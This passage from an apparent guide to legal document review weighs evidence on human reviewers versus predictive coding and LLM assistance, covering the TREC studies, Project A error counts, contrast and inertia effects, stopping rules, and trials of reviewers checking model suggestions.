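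The group also objects to the choice of teams. Grossman and Cormack picked two of eleven because they expected those two to show what technology could do. Average recall was 41.4% across all 24 sets of results that the eleven teams submitted, against 59.3% for the human readers. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of requests, but it doesn't support the idea that software generally finds more. Grossman and Cormack applied a statistical correction for having chosen from eleven teams, and their result still held. The correction guards against mistaking a team's luck for skill, but it can't predict whether a law firm's own vendor will perform like Waterloo or like one of the teams that found a fifth of the documents.

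The appeals may also have skewed the figures. Software teams won about 90% of their appeals on average, while the readers had no chance to defend their decisions. Keeling and colleagues draw on a reanalysis of the data by William Webber, an information scientist. The organisers had sampled only lightly from the documents that no software team had selected, so each sampled document represented many others, and a successful appeal about one of them could count for up to 150 times as much as an appeal about another document. Webber calculated that without this extrapolation from the sample, the law students' precision on one request rises from 5% to 41%. However, the sample held a much higher share of responsive documents than the collection did, so 41% overestimates the precision they would have achieved by reading everything.

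Professional reviewers made the errors that Grossman and Cormack classified, and they also read for the two requests on which human recall collapsed. This weakens another objection, from Keeling and colleagues, who doubt that volunteer law students can represent practising lawyers and treat the many plain errors as a sign of this. Webber's evidence points to supervision instead. He removed readers who marked an unusually high or low share of documents as responsive and gave their work to more reliable colleagues, which generally improved the results on every request but football. On football the professionals had already matched Waterloo, which Keeling's group takes as a sign that the review was properly managed.

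Much of the dispute is therefore about whom to compare. Grossman and Cormack asked whether a good software team can beat the kind of reviewers that firms hire, and two strong teams are enough to answer that. Keeling and colleagues want to know how software compares with capable, closely supervised lawyers, which can't be answered from the TREC data. They also point out that hardly anyone now reads a whole collection by eye. The useful comparison would be between software alone and people working with search terms or software, and they knew of no study that had made it.

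### Whether a human reading after the ranking helps

The two groups also disagreed about the value of reading what the model selects, and Keeling and colleagues supplied their own data on this question. In a real case they call Project A, a model ranked more than ten million documents, and the team set a cut-off intended to give 75% recall. First-level reviewers then read documents above the cut-off, and subject-matter experts blindly re-judged a random sample of 1,602 documents from that set.

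The 2020 article reported that human reading had raised precision from 80.69% to 96.4% and lowered recall by 2.67 points. Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review* that both results were wrong. The published table gave the experts' verdicts on the 218 documents that reviewers had rejected, but not on the 1,384 they had accepted, and precision can't be calculated without the verdicts on accepted documents. The 96.4% appears instead to be the share of the sample that reviewers had not wrongly rejected. Grossman and Cormack inferred the missing numbers from other figures in the article and estimated that precision had risen to 89.31% and recall had fallen to 71.69%.

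Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Against the Machines*, conceded the miscalculation and published the missing verdicts.

| | Experts: responsive | Experts: not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted | 1,190 | 194 | 1,384 |
| Reviewers rejected | 57 | 161 | 218 |
| Total | 1,247 | 355 | 1,602 |

On these figures, precision rose from 77.84% to 85.98% and recall fell from 75% to 71.57%. Reviewers overturned the model 218 times and were right in 161 cases, about three in four. They also let through 194 of the 355 irrelevant documents. Human review therefore produced 104 more correct decisions than the model's selection alone, but it also removed responsive documents that the model had found.

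Keeling and colleagues add that the final production reached 92.7% recall, largely because it included attachments and other related documents that had scored below the cut-off. Their calculation subtracts only the responsive documents estimated to remain in the discard pile. It seems to leave out responsive documents that reviewers wrongly rejected, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

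By this stage the groups' estimates differed by only a few points. Grossman and Cormack called it unremarkable that human review gains precision but loses recall, and noted that one case without confidence intervals couldn't establish anyone's superiority. Keeling's group answered that it had never claimed absolute superiority for people, although both its articles have "superiority" in their titles. It said that keeping hundreds of thousands of irrelevant documents out of a production was a substantial benefit.

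People still disagree about which error matters more, and the parties to a lawsuit have opposite interests. In the pump case, the factory suffers when reviewers reject a responsive document, while the manufacturer suffers when they let through an irrelevant but embarrassing one. In 2020 Keeling and colleagues wrote that recall matters more to lawyers, regulators and courts. In 2021 they predicted that precision would become more important, but acknowledged that some receiving parties dislike gaining it at the expense of recall.

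### Letting people steer the search

A person can also intervene earlier, by choosing which documents a reviewer should see. The TREC Total Recall Track tested this in 2016 with 34 search topics on a collection of Jeb Bush's emails. A server replaced the reviewer and returned relevance decisions made beforehand. Automatic systems received only the topic description and these decisions. In the semi-automatic entries, people could also run searches, do research and read documents themselves.

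The main score is the share of relevant documents among those a system submits, when it submits as many documents as the topic has relevant ones. For a topic with 38 relevant documents, the system submits 38. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports average scores of 0.71 for the automatic baseline and 0.67 and 0.51 for the semi-automatic entries. The gap between 0.71 and 0.67 is small enough to be chance, but the gap between either of these and 0.51 is too large for that.

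The team that scored 0.67 had also read more than a hundred documents per topic, on average, before submitting any. On the topic with 38 relevant documents, it read 83 and submitted 38, 33 of them relevant. When the other two systems were allowed 83 submissions, each found 37 of the relevant documents. Adjusting for this extra reading across all topics raised the baseline to 0.79 and the weaker semi-automatic entry to 0.61, while the team stayed at 0.67. The team argued that the official relevance decisions were flawed and supplied its own corrected version. Scored against that version, the baseline and the team were almost equal, at 0.74 and 0.73.

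Grossman and colleagues also coordinated the track, and the baseline implemented continuous active learning, the method Grossman and Cormack promote. They write that they had expected the best human-assisted entries to win, as in earlier TREC tasks. Those entries did better on some topics, but not consistently. Two human teams can't represent everyone who might steer a search, but the result does put the burden of proof on a lawyer who wants to override the ranking by instinct. The result isn't evidence against human judgement of individual documents, because the automatic system relied on a recorded human decision for every document it submitted.

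In *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (2017), Cormack and Grossman compared the method with one dedicated expert. Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, had read all 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration to decide which to make public. More than two years later, he judged 2,798 of them again without seeing his first decisions. He contradicted his first decision on 901 of them, and judged those a third time, again without seeing his earlier decisions. The 2,798 emails were not a simple random sample, so this doesn't mean he would change his mind about a third of all the emails.

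Cormack and Grossman used Christman's first decisions to simulate him as the reviewer in active learning. They concluded that he could have achieved the same recall and better precision this way, while reading far fewer emails. The complaint about careless volunteers does not apply, since the same expert made the decisions and set the standard for judging them. But this was a simulation based on decisions Christman made during a full manual reading, and the researchers acknowledge that the order of documents and the proportion of relevant ones can influence people's judgements.

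One version of their method is a useful compromise between reading everything twice and never checking. The software estimates where in the ranking relevant documents become scarce, then treats everything before that point as relevant and everything after it as irrelevant. A second person needs to review a document only if the first reviewer disagrees with the software. In Project A, a similar step would have sent the 218 rejected documents to an expert, who could have recovered the 57 responsive ones. It would not have caught the 194 irrelevant documents that the reviewers and the model both accepted.

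### Carrying the lessons over to LLM review

All these experiments predate review by large language models. They tested human-written queries and models that weigh words, so their accuracy figures can't be used to recommend or reject a large language model. But their mistakes show what to look for in a newer comparison.

The questions a buyer should ask a seller apply to LLM review too. A lawyer shown an accuracy figure should also ask which model and version produced it, since a figure for one model may not hold for its successor. If the people who wrote the instructions reworded them until the labels matched the answers to the test documents, they repeated the fault that spoiled the Verizon comparison. The human reviewers in the test should have had ordinary supervision and the same instructions as the model.

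The kinds of human error at TREC also suggest where an LLM might differ from a human reviewer. An LLM doesn't get bored after 2,000 emails, so it may be less likely to overlook a request for fantasy football dues. But it also works from written guidelines and can misread them. A reviewer who misunderstands the guidelines miscodes only her own batch, whereas a model may repeat the mistake throughout the collection. A consistent error does more damage, but a sample is more likely to expose it, and the lawyers can then reword the instruction and rerun the model.

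### A rule for assigning the work

Neither people nor software win often enough to justify giving one of them the whole job. The evidence supports dividing the work according to four features of each judgement:

- **The cost of a miss.** The more harm a missed document does, the less a team can leave to a single method of finding it.
- **The cost of a wrongful disclosure.** If sending out the wrong document does serious harm, a person should read it first.
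- **The time needed to check an answer.** Human checking suits judgements that a reviewer can confirm in seconds. If she has to redo the whole analysis, the model's answer saves her little.
- **The rarity of the target.** The rarer it is, the stronger the case for letting software narrow the field before people read, as the prepay request showed.

The first two features can conflict, and Project A shows how to weigh them. Let *M* be the cost of losing a responsive document and *D* the cost of producing an irrelevant one. Reading the 1,602 selected documents removed 161 irrelevant ones and lost 57 responsive ones, so it was worthwhile if

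161*D* − 57*M* > the cost of reading 1,602 documents.

Even if reading were free, it would be worthwhile only if losing a document was less than about 2.8 times as harmful as wrongly producing one (161 ÷ 57). Nobody can measure these harms exactly, and another team of reviewers would have different error counts. But a supervising lawyer usually knows whether the irrelevant documents in a case are canteen notices or medical records, which may be enough to decide.

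| | Responsiveness | Privilege | Documents that decide the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | Moderate for most documents | High, because a missed document goes to the other side | Very high |
| Cost of wrongful disclosure | Low, unless the contents are sensitive | High | None from the search itself |
| Checking an answer | Often takes seconds | Slower, and depends on who wrote to whom and why | Slow, and requires knowledge of the case |
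| Rarity | Often a few per cent or less | Varies with the files collected | Extreme |
| Who does what | Model ranks, people check its selections where *D* justifies it | Model flags, lawyers decide before production | Lawyers search and read, with the ranking as one aid |

The model is best suited to judging **responsiveness**, because responsive documents are usually scarce, most single errors do limited harm, and Waterloo's reviewers could confirm a prediction in about three seconds. The model should choose which documents people read, and the team should check a sample of the rest. Whether people then read every selected document depends on the balance between *D* and *M*. If they do, a more experienced lawyer should recheck the documents they reject, since about a quarter of those rejections in Project A were wrong.

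**Privilege** calls for a person to judge each document at risk. In a 2012 survey cited by Keeling and colleagues, 66% of the lawyers said that the risk of accidental disclosure would inhibit their use of predictive coding. A privileged memo may set out the weaknesses in the client's case, and even if an agreement lets the client claw it back, the other side may already have read it. Software can still help by flagging lawyers' names and legal language, but a team that reads only the flagged documents lets the software decide on all the others. It is safer to read every document due for production. If there are too many, lawyers should at least read the files of people who regularly dealt with counsel, whatever scores the model gave them.

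So few documents decide a case that a model's average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it finds them. Keeling and colleagues estimate that a jury trial uses about 150 documents at most, out of hundreds of thousands or millions produced. In Project A, they looked up the model's scores for 1,015 exhibits, mainly from depositions, where lawyers question witnesses before trial. The median score was 95 out of 100, but 425 exhibits scored below 90 and one scored 1.31. They concluded that predictive coding can't reliably pick out key documents.

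The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. A score below 90 may still be well above the cut-off, and the model had learned to recognise responsive documents, not important ones. More than half of the exhibits scored in the top tenth of the scale, though very few documents in the whole collection did. No one tested whether reviewers would have spotted the exhibits on a first reading. Even so, a responsiveness score doesn't measure importance and isn't a substitute for knowing the case.

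In the pump review, the model can show reviewers most of the ordinary correspondence about leaks, but it misses the one-line message about Rotterdam, which it ranked far below the cut-off. A lawyer who has interviewed the engineers and heard about a failed seal in Rotterdam can find that message in a minute by searching for the city's name.

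## Deciding what reviewers see: order, scores and bare labels

A contract reviewer may see the model's score for each document, a label such as "responsive", or the document's place in the queue. None of these explains why the model gave its answer, but each can influence her decision. The other documents in her batch can also influence it, even if the software shows no score.

### How the rest of the batch changes a judgement

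*Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016) reports a laboratory study in which people judged the same documents mixed into different review sets. In some sets, the other documents were chosen at random or by uncertainty sampling, which picks those that are hardest for a model to classify. In others, they were chosen by relevance sampling, which picks the highest-scored documents, as continuous active learning (CAL) does. People called the same documents relevant 54% of the time in the random and uncertain sets, but only 42% of the time in the sets of likely relevant documents. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 5,000 trials.

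Smucker and Jethani had found the same pattern in *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (2010). Their participants were more likely to call a document relevant when few documents in the list were relevant than when most were.

People accepted fewer of the documents that the software had chosen as likely relevant, whereas deferring to it would have led them to accept more. This looks like a contrast effect. After twenty emails that describe a leaking seal in detail, a passing mention of the seal seems too slight to count. So a reviewer who disagrees with the model more often in a batch rich in relevant documents may have raised her standard without noticing, rather than resisted automation bias.

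A stricter standard does not always make a reviewer less accurate, because some of the extra documents she rejects are irrelevant. Jethani (2011), in *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour*, gave participants sets in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the documents were relevant. They made the most mistakes in the 90% sets and the fewest in the 50% sets, though the difference between 10% and 50% was not statistically significant. A contrast effect, in which seeing many relevant documents makes a reviewer stricter, would help to explain this result. If 90 of 100 documents are relevant, a stricter reviewer risks rejecting some of those 90 and can correctly reject at most ten.

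Under CAL, early batches contain many relevant documents and late ones few. If the contrast effect seen in the laboratory also occurs there, reviewers will be stricter at the start than near the end, under the same written instructions. In the pump review, a reviewer in the first week might reject a long email about a trade fair that has one line on the seal, then accept one just like it in the last week.

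Some researchers who screen medical studies have a related worry about rank-order bias, meaning that a record's position in the ranking could influence the decision to include it. Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini (2026) report this concern in *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, which examined 111 literature reviews whose teams had used AI tools, most often to screen titles and abstracts. They did not measure the bias. The laboratory results make some effect of this kind plausible, but reviewers would not necessarily trust the top of the list.

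### Near-duplicates and the document just before

The organisers of TREC have long tried to keep rankings from influencing their assessors, usually by presenting documents in order of identification number. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, checked how consistent the resulting judgements were by searching the test collections for near-duplicates, such as a news agency's repeated release of one story, and comparing the assessor's decisions on each pair.

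Assessors contradicted themselves on 15% to 19% of the duplicate pairs in which they had marked at least one copy relevant. They had no ranking to defer to, so hiding the score removes only one source of error. Copies judged differently tended to be further apart in the queue. In the largest collection, an average of 213 documents separated them, compared with 131 for copies judged alike. The difference was statistically significant in three of the five collections. Similar documents in between seemed to remind assessors of their earlier decision.

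Assessors also showed what Scholer and colleagues call inertia. In the largest collection, 20% of all judgements were "relevant", compared with 42% for documents that came straight after one marked relevant. Relevant documents may cluster together, so the researchers used the near-duplicates for a better test. Assessors rejected the first copy and accepted the second 3% of the time overall, but 8% of the time when the document just before the second copy had been marked relevant.

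Inertia moves a reviewer's judgement closer to her previous one, while contrast shifts it away from the typical document in the batch. Both can affect the same reviewer at once. She may give an email the benefit of the doubt because it follows a relevant one, even though forty highly relevant emails earlier in the day have made her stricter overall.

For one TREC collection, a separate group of assessors ran their own searches and judged the ranked results. They contradicted themselves on 8% of near-duplicate pairs, compared with 16% for the assessors who worked in number order. Scholer and colleagues suggest that ranked lists bring similar documents close together. The two groups judged partly different documents, so the order may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison is a reason to avoid shuffling a batch so thoroughly that near-duplicates end up hours apart.

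### An experiment with predictions on the screen

In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) showed reviewers the model's answer, which none of the studies above did. The reviewers worked on British government documents. Before a department transfers its records to a public archive, someone must check them for information that the Freedom of Information Act exempts from release. As in a privilege review, the aim is to catch documents that should be withheld, and people still read every one.

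The eight participants had a background in politics or international relations and knew the Act, but they weren't professional sensitivity reviewers. After an hour's training and eight practice documents, each reviewed three batches of 20, looking for personal information and for material that could harm international relations. Every batch contained five sensitive documents. The screen showed no predictions for one batch, predictions from an imperfect classifier for another, and predictions that were always right for the third. Participants knew that the classifier could make mistakes but not how accurate it was in any batch.

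The researchers simulated both classifiers so that they could control the errors, and they picked errors that looked believable for each document. The imperfect classifier flagged three of the five sensitive documents and cleared 12 of the 15 harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of document, was (3/5 + 12/15) ÷ 2 = 0.7, close to that of real classifiers at the time. A panel above the text showed the prediction and a confidence score, so participants saw the prediction before they read the document.

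The published success rates convert into the following counts of judgements for all eight people together.

| | No prediction | Imperfect classifier | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents the classifier flagged | – | 24 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sensitive documents the reviewers caught | 13 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Harmless documents the classifier cleared | – | 96 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
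| Harmless documents the reviewers cleared | 82 of 120 | 96 of 120 | 93 of 120 |
| Reviewers' balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Average reading speed, words per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

Predictions made these reviewers faster and more accurate. Without predictions, their balanced accuracy was no better than chance, and even the imperfect classifier raised it substantially. On a measure that gives extra weight to missed sensitive documents, the improvement over no predictions was statistically significant with the perfect classifier but not with the imperfect one.

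Part of the difference between conditions may come from the documents, because each condition used a different set of 20. A single expert supplied the right answers for each document, and in an earlier study such experts agreed with one another only moderately. There were only eight reviewers, so one unusual person can noticeably shift an average.

### What happened when the prediction was wrong

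McDonald and colleagues do not separately report how often reviewers accepted the classifier's errors, the most direct measure of over-reliance, but some of it can be worked out from the totals. Across the eight reviewers, the imperfect classifier made 160 predictions, of which 120 were right, and the reviewers made 119 correct decisions. Since every document was either sensitive or not, each overturned prediction either corrected an error or created one, so the reviewers must have created exactly one more error than they corrected.

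The individual results show that the reviewers together corrected at least seven of the classifier's 40 errors and overturned at least eight of its correct predictions. One reviewer, for example, caught four of the five sensitive documents when the classifier had flagged only three, so she must have found at least one that it missed. The reviewers used some judgement of their own rather than simply copying what the panel showed, but on balance it did not make them more accurate than the classifier.

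The batch with perfect predictions shows under-reliance more clearly, because every overturn there was a mistake by the expert panel's standard. The eight reviewers overturned 33 of 160 correct predictions, and each overturned at least one. They cleared six documents the panel had flagged as sensitive and held back 27 harmless ones.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that governments could hire less experienced reviewers, assist them with predictions, and keep the experts for riskier documents. Their results support the view that a classifier helps such reviewers, but give less support to the idea that the reviewers guard against the classifier's errors, since the reviewers and classifier together did no better than an imperfect classifier alone. A law firm that shows privilege predictions to new contract reviewers should ask whether it is paying for help for the reviewers or for a check on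 the classifier. The results might be different with experienced lawyers, whose unaided judgement would probably be much better than chance, and McDonald and colleagues call for research with experts.

### Confidence scores and the time it takes to disagree

Reviewers should be able to use a confidence score to decide when to look harder. In this experiment, reviewers agreed with the classifier more as its displayed confidence rose, and the differences were significant in an overall test. But no single comparison between low, medium and high confidence was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers had assigned the scores largely at random, then checked that the scores looked credible, so the scores carried little information about whether a prediction was right. Any extra agreement at high confidence was therefore mostly a response to the displayed number.

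Confidence did not significantly change how fast reviewers worked, but they read significantly faster when they agreed with the prediction than when they disagreed, by about 95 words per minute.

| Reviewer's decision | No prediction shown | Agreed with prediction | Disagreed with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 120 words per minute | 165 | 116 |
| Not sensitive | 224 | 288 | 188 |

At these speeds, a reviewer clears a harmless 500-word document in about 104 seconds if the classifier has also cleared it, and in about 159 seconds if the classifier has flagged it. McDonald and colleagues suggest that in the second case she rechecks the document in case she missed something. Difficult documents may also cause both the delay and the disagreement, so the panel may not be responsible for the whole 55-second difference. Even so, a contract reviewer whose manager counts documents per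 hour has a reason to agree with the model whether or not she trusts it.

The researchers tried to make agreeing with the classifier take some work by requiring participants to comment briefly on every decision and highlight the sensitive text in any document they called sensitive. To properly accept a "sensitive" prediction, participants had to find something to highlight. Accepting a "not sensitive" prediction required only the comment, so the safeguard was weakest for sensitive documents that the classifier had missed. Privilege review has the same imbalance, because a lawyer can highlight the advice that makes an email privileged but has nothing to highlight when an email contains no advice.

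### Human decisions that retrain the model

In an ordinary ranked review, a reviewer's swayed judgement affects one document. Under continuous active learning (CAL), the model retrains on that judgement, so it also affects which documents people see next.

Suppose a fitter's note reads "weeping again at the shaft end, same as March". It describes a leak without the usual words, so the model gives it a low score. A reviewer sees the score, takes the note for routine maintenance and marks it not responsive. The model is then trained on her decision and will tend to score similar notes lower. Her decision appears to confirm the original score, even though that score influenced it.

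A consistent narrowing of what reviewers accept could do more harm than one mistaken example among several thousand, which may change very little. Roegiest (2017), in *On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery*, studied surrogate assessors, who label training documents in place of the person with authority to decide, as contract reviewers do for the supervising lawyer. Surrogates appeared to be inferior trainers because they differed about what was relevant, not because they were worse at recognising it. Several techniques that broadened a surrogate's idea of relevance improved the results substantially, and in some cases the surrogate then rivalled the authority.

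The contrast effect could therefore also affect the model's training. Relevance sampling gives reviewers early batches that are rich in relevant documents, which seem to make people stricter. The model may then learn from a narrower standard than the same reviewers would have applied to a mixed batch. Roegiest's thesis doesn't report a test of that whole sequence, so this is an inference from two separate findings. Supervisors probably can't detect the change by timing the work, since the thesis found no substantial difference in judging time between the sampling methods.

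### A review that stops too soon

The same decisions often determine when the review ends. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, call a stopping rule "heuristic" if it relies only on the labels that reviewers produce during the review. A common one ends the review when one or more recent batches contain few responsive documents, because as these documents become scarcer, finding the next one eventually costs more than it is worth. But the rule can count only the documents that reviewers mark responsive, and it has no particular connection with a recall target.

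Suppose the pump manufacturer's team stops reviewing as soon as fewer than 5% of the documents in a batch of 200 are responsive. The software serves a low-ranked batch that contains 20 responsive documents, or 10%. The reviewers can see the scores, so they expect little and find only nine. The software records 4.5% and the review ends. The team believes it had to read about 22 documents to find each responsive one, when careful reviewers would have found one in every ten.

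Suppose that the next five batches would have contained 18, 16, 14, 12 and 10 responsive documents. Careful reviewers would have continued through all five, because the share of responsive documents never falls below 5%. The team has therefore lost 81 documents. Reviewers opened and rejected 11 of these, and those errors of commission led the team to stop before reaching the other 70, which became errors of omission. In a collection with 8,000 responsive documents, this lowers recall by about one percentage point. The loss would be larger if responsive documents tailed off over fifty batches instead of five.

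The general relation is simple. If *r* is the true share of responsive documents in a batch and *s* is the share of them that reviewers recognise, the software records a share of *r* × *s*, and the review stops when

*r* < 5% ÷ *s*.

If reviewers recognise only 45% of the responsive documents, a rule to stop when they mark fewer than 5% of a batch responsive can end the review when about 11% of the batch is responsive. Requiring two low batches in a row makes a chance stop less likely but doesn't correct for missed documents, because the same reviewers would find only about eight of the 18 responsive documents in the next batch, or 4% of the batch. This calculation assumes that reviewers never mark an irrelevant document responsive. If they had also marked two canteen emails responsive, those errors would have raised the first batch to 5.5% and kept the review going.

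Other stopping rules react less abruptly. Yang and colleagues describe one that ends the review after 2,399 + 1.2*R* documents, where *R* is the number of responsive documents found so far. Under that rule, eleven wrongful rejections end the review only about 13 documents earlier.

Medical screeners often stop after a fixed number of consecutive exclusions. Abogunrin and colleagues found reviews that cited a lack of validated stopping rules as a problem. Suppose a team stops after 100 consecutive exclusions, and 2% of the remaining records are eligible. If the screener recognises every eligible record, the chance that the next 100 will all be exclusions is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If she overlooks half of them, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

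The 45% in the pump example is invented, and laboratory results on contrast suggest the opposite effect, that reviewers become more lenient in lean batches, which would keep a review going longer than necessary. The effect of visible low scores might be stronger than this leniency, equal to it or weaker. Roegiest and Cormack changed how the set was selected, while McDonald and colleagues changed the predictions on the screen, so neither experiment shows what happens when a reviewer sees a low score in a lean batch. A team can test this on its own review by giving one late batch to a second group who can't see the scores.

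### Setting up the screen

Whoever configures the software has to settle three things that a vendor's defaults will otherwise settle.

| Setting | What speaks for it | What speaks against it | How direct the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score or label | Non-expert reviewers became faster and more accurate | It invites deference, and disagreeing takes longer | McDonald and colleagues compared predictions with none, but always showed the label and confidence together |
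| Sort by score within a batch | Similar documents may fall close together, which helps consistency | A document's position reveals its score even if the number is hidden | Indirect: Scholer and colleagues compared ranked lists with number order, using different assessors |
| Tell reviewers how many responsive documents to expect | They need not guess from the documents they have just seen | They may treat the figure as a quota | Indirect: Jethani varied the actual share of relevant documents |

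For responsiveness, the better default is to hide the score and label until the reviewer has recorded her decision. Lawyers can usually judge an ordinary email in seconds, so a label saves them little time, and their decisions are more useful as training data if the model has not influenced them. The software can then compare the reviewer's decision with the model's label and send disagreements to a more senior lawyer. Where the documents are difficult and the reviewers inexperienced, as in the government study, hiding a good prediction may cause more errors than it prevents. A firm can check which approach works better by trying both on a few hundred documents.

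Even when the score is hidden, reviewers can guess it from the order of the documents. Reviewers on a CAL project know that the software serves the highest-scored documents first, so by the sixth week they expect few relevant documents in any batch. Adding some high-scored and some randomly chosen documents to the low-scored ones would help. Reviewers could infer less about each document from a mixed batch, and the mix would be closer to the balanced sets in which Jethani's participants made the fewest mistakes. Mixing does mean extra reading, because most randomly chosen documents are irrelevant. The stopping rule must also exclude the added documents from its count, or the high-scored ones will make a poor batch look productive.

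Within a batch, the software should keep near-duplicates and email threads together and shuffle the groups. This preserves the reminders that seem to make assessors more consistent, but the order no longer reveals the ranking.

It is less clear whether reviewers should know the expected share of responsive documents. McDonald and colleagues took a middle course, telling participants that sensitive documents would be in the minority but not how many there were. A reviewer told to expect "about 5%" may stop looking carefully after finding ten in a batch of 200, while a reviewer told nothing will probably form an expectation anyway from the last few batches. Until someone compares giving a figure with giving none in a real review, a supervisor could reasonably follow the same middle course and tell reviewers that the share will vary from batch to batch.

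## Having reviewers check the model's suggested answers

A large language model can give a reason for each label and quote the passage that supports it. This gives the reviewer more to check than a bare label or score would, but also more that could persuade her. The experiment closest to document review is a 2026 trial in which law students checked court files with a language model's answers on screen.

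### A trial on debt cases

A court grants a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so usually nobody but the court looks for faults in the claim. Court staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and have about four minutes for each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. About 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim brought too late, and 10% should have led to a smaller award.

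The researchers then built an assistant that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. A case file averages about 55 pages, some of them scanned. For each legal question, the software retrieves the four or ten pages that look most relevant, and the model copies out the passages and tables needed for an answer. The software discards any extract it can't find in the original file. The model then answers "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and writes a short explanation that cites the remaining extracts. Users can open the original page with the cited passage highlighted.

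The 66 law students had 80 minutes of training, which a court attorney helped design, before they reviewed any cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups in separate rooms, and only one group saw the assistant's answers. Each student checked the same 12 cases against seven requirements, with a timer allowing ten minutes per case. One requirement was that sworn evidence support the date of the last payment and that the claim fall within four years of that date, and another was that the evidence support the debtor's last known address. Three research assistants had independently reviewed every case beforehand, and their majority decision on each requirement counted as the correct answer.

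Students with the assistant were about 94% accurate, compared with 88% for those without it, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. They were also 25.9% faster on the average requirement. Their confidence in their answers barely changed. With 204 case reviews per group, the paper's published rates convert to the following counts.

| Requirement | Defects present | Defects caught: unaided, aided | Valid items wrongly rejected: unaided, aided |
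|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 29, 31 | 42, 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13, 12 | 25, 9 |
| Request matches the original claim | 18 | 11, 17 | 13, 18 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11, 12 | 26, 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3, 3 | 22, 11 |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 0 | – | 10, 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | 7, 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67, 75 | 145, 77 |

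The aided group made 76 fewer errors, and 68 of those were false alarms avoided. Unaided students often rejected valid items because they failed to find evidence that was in the file, and a highlighted quotation obviously helps with that. The aided group caught only eight more real defects, six of them from a single requirement. Recall on the debtor's address fell from 0.68 to 0.63, but that is a difference of one case out of 19, so it isn't evidence that the assistant did harm. Still, for a lawyer who mainly fears missed documents, the trial is less reassuring than its average accuracy suggests.

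### What the students did with wrong suggestions

Worledge and colleagues also report the assistant's accuracy without a human check, which implies about 106 errors, compared with 91 for students who used it and 167 for students who worked alone. The aided students therefore corrected about 15 more errors than they introduced. The eight reviewers in the British sensitivity experiment introduced slightly more errors than they corrected, although they saw only a label and a score.

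According to the researchers, students caught most of the assistant's 106 mistakes, so they accepted at most 52. At least 39 of the students' 91 errors must therefore have been correct suggestions that they rejected. The students both over-relied and under-relied on the assistant, which can't be seen from the average improvement.

To estimate over-reliance, the researchers looked for items that an unaided student judged correctly but for which an aided student accepted a wrong answer. They found a few such cases under most of the requirements. More often, an aided student accepted a right answer that an unaided student had missed. Because the aided and unaided students were different people, the comparison can't prove that any particular student would have done better without the assistant. It does show that citations at best reduced over-reliance without eliminating it.

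### How far the result carries over

The most serious limit is that only 11 of the 204 case reviews involved a defect that should have barred judgment outright. Unaided students rejected eight of those and aided students rejected nine, a difference too small to base a policy on. The paper also doesn't explain why it analyses only 204 reviews per group, when 66 students reading 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, or about 396 per group.

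The timer also complicates the comparison. When time ran out, the software marked every unfinished requirement as "satisfied". Most requirements were satisfied, so this was usually correct, but it missed any defect the student had not reached. The unaided group was slower and presumably ran out of time more often, so the rule may have raised that group's accuracy while lowering its recall.

Court staff have about four minutes rather than ten. Judging from the trial's timings, students spent around six minutes on the seven requirements without help and a little over four with it, so even the assisted reviews took longer than staff have. Someone with less time might use the quotations to work faster, or might stop opening them. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a shorter limit could make the assistant more valuable for catching defects, but they didn't test one.

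The students were new to the task, while court attorneys may have handled hundreds of cases. Yet the court had rejected none of the 92 requests in one sample, although six had defects that should have barred judgment. Students working without the assistant were far stricter, perhaps because they had more time and an explicit checklist. The assistant might help the court more than it helped the students, and the researchers are planning a year-long study at the court to test this.

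Most of the seven questions were about facts that appear at a definite place in a file, such as a date or an address, whereas responsiveness in discovery often depends on what a vague sentence refers to. The model is also older than those now on sale. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but reviewers would then get less practice in rejecting them.

### Highlights without an answer

The trial compared cited answers with no help, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from the quotations and how much from the answers. An earlier experiment separated two similar kinds of help. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 US law students three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and asked them about the facts and whether the plaintiff should win. One group saw a one-sentence summary written by a model, a second saw the complaint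 with words shaded by how much they had influenced that summary, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

Shading alone cut the average time by 30%, from about 22 minutes to under 16, while summaries alone saved no time. Students with both were faster than those with neither but slower than those with only shading, although the evidence for the latter difference is weak. Accuracy on the factual questions was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. Neither kind of help changed the students' opinions about who should win or made them less likely to scroll to the end of the complaint.

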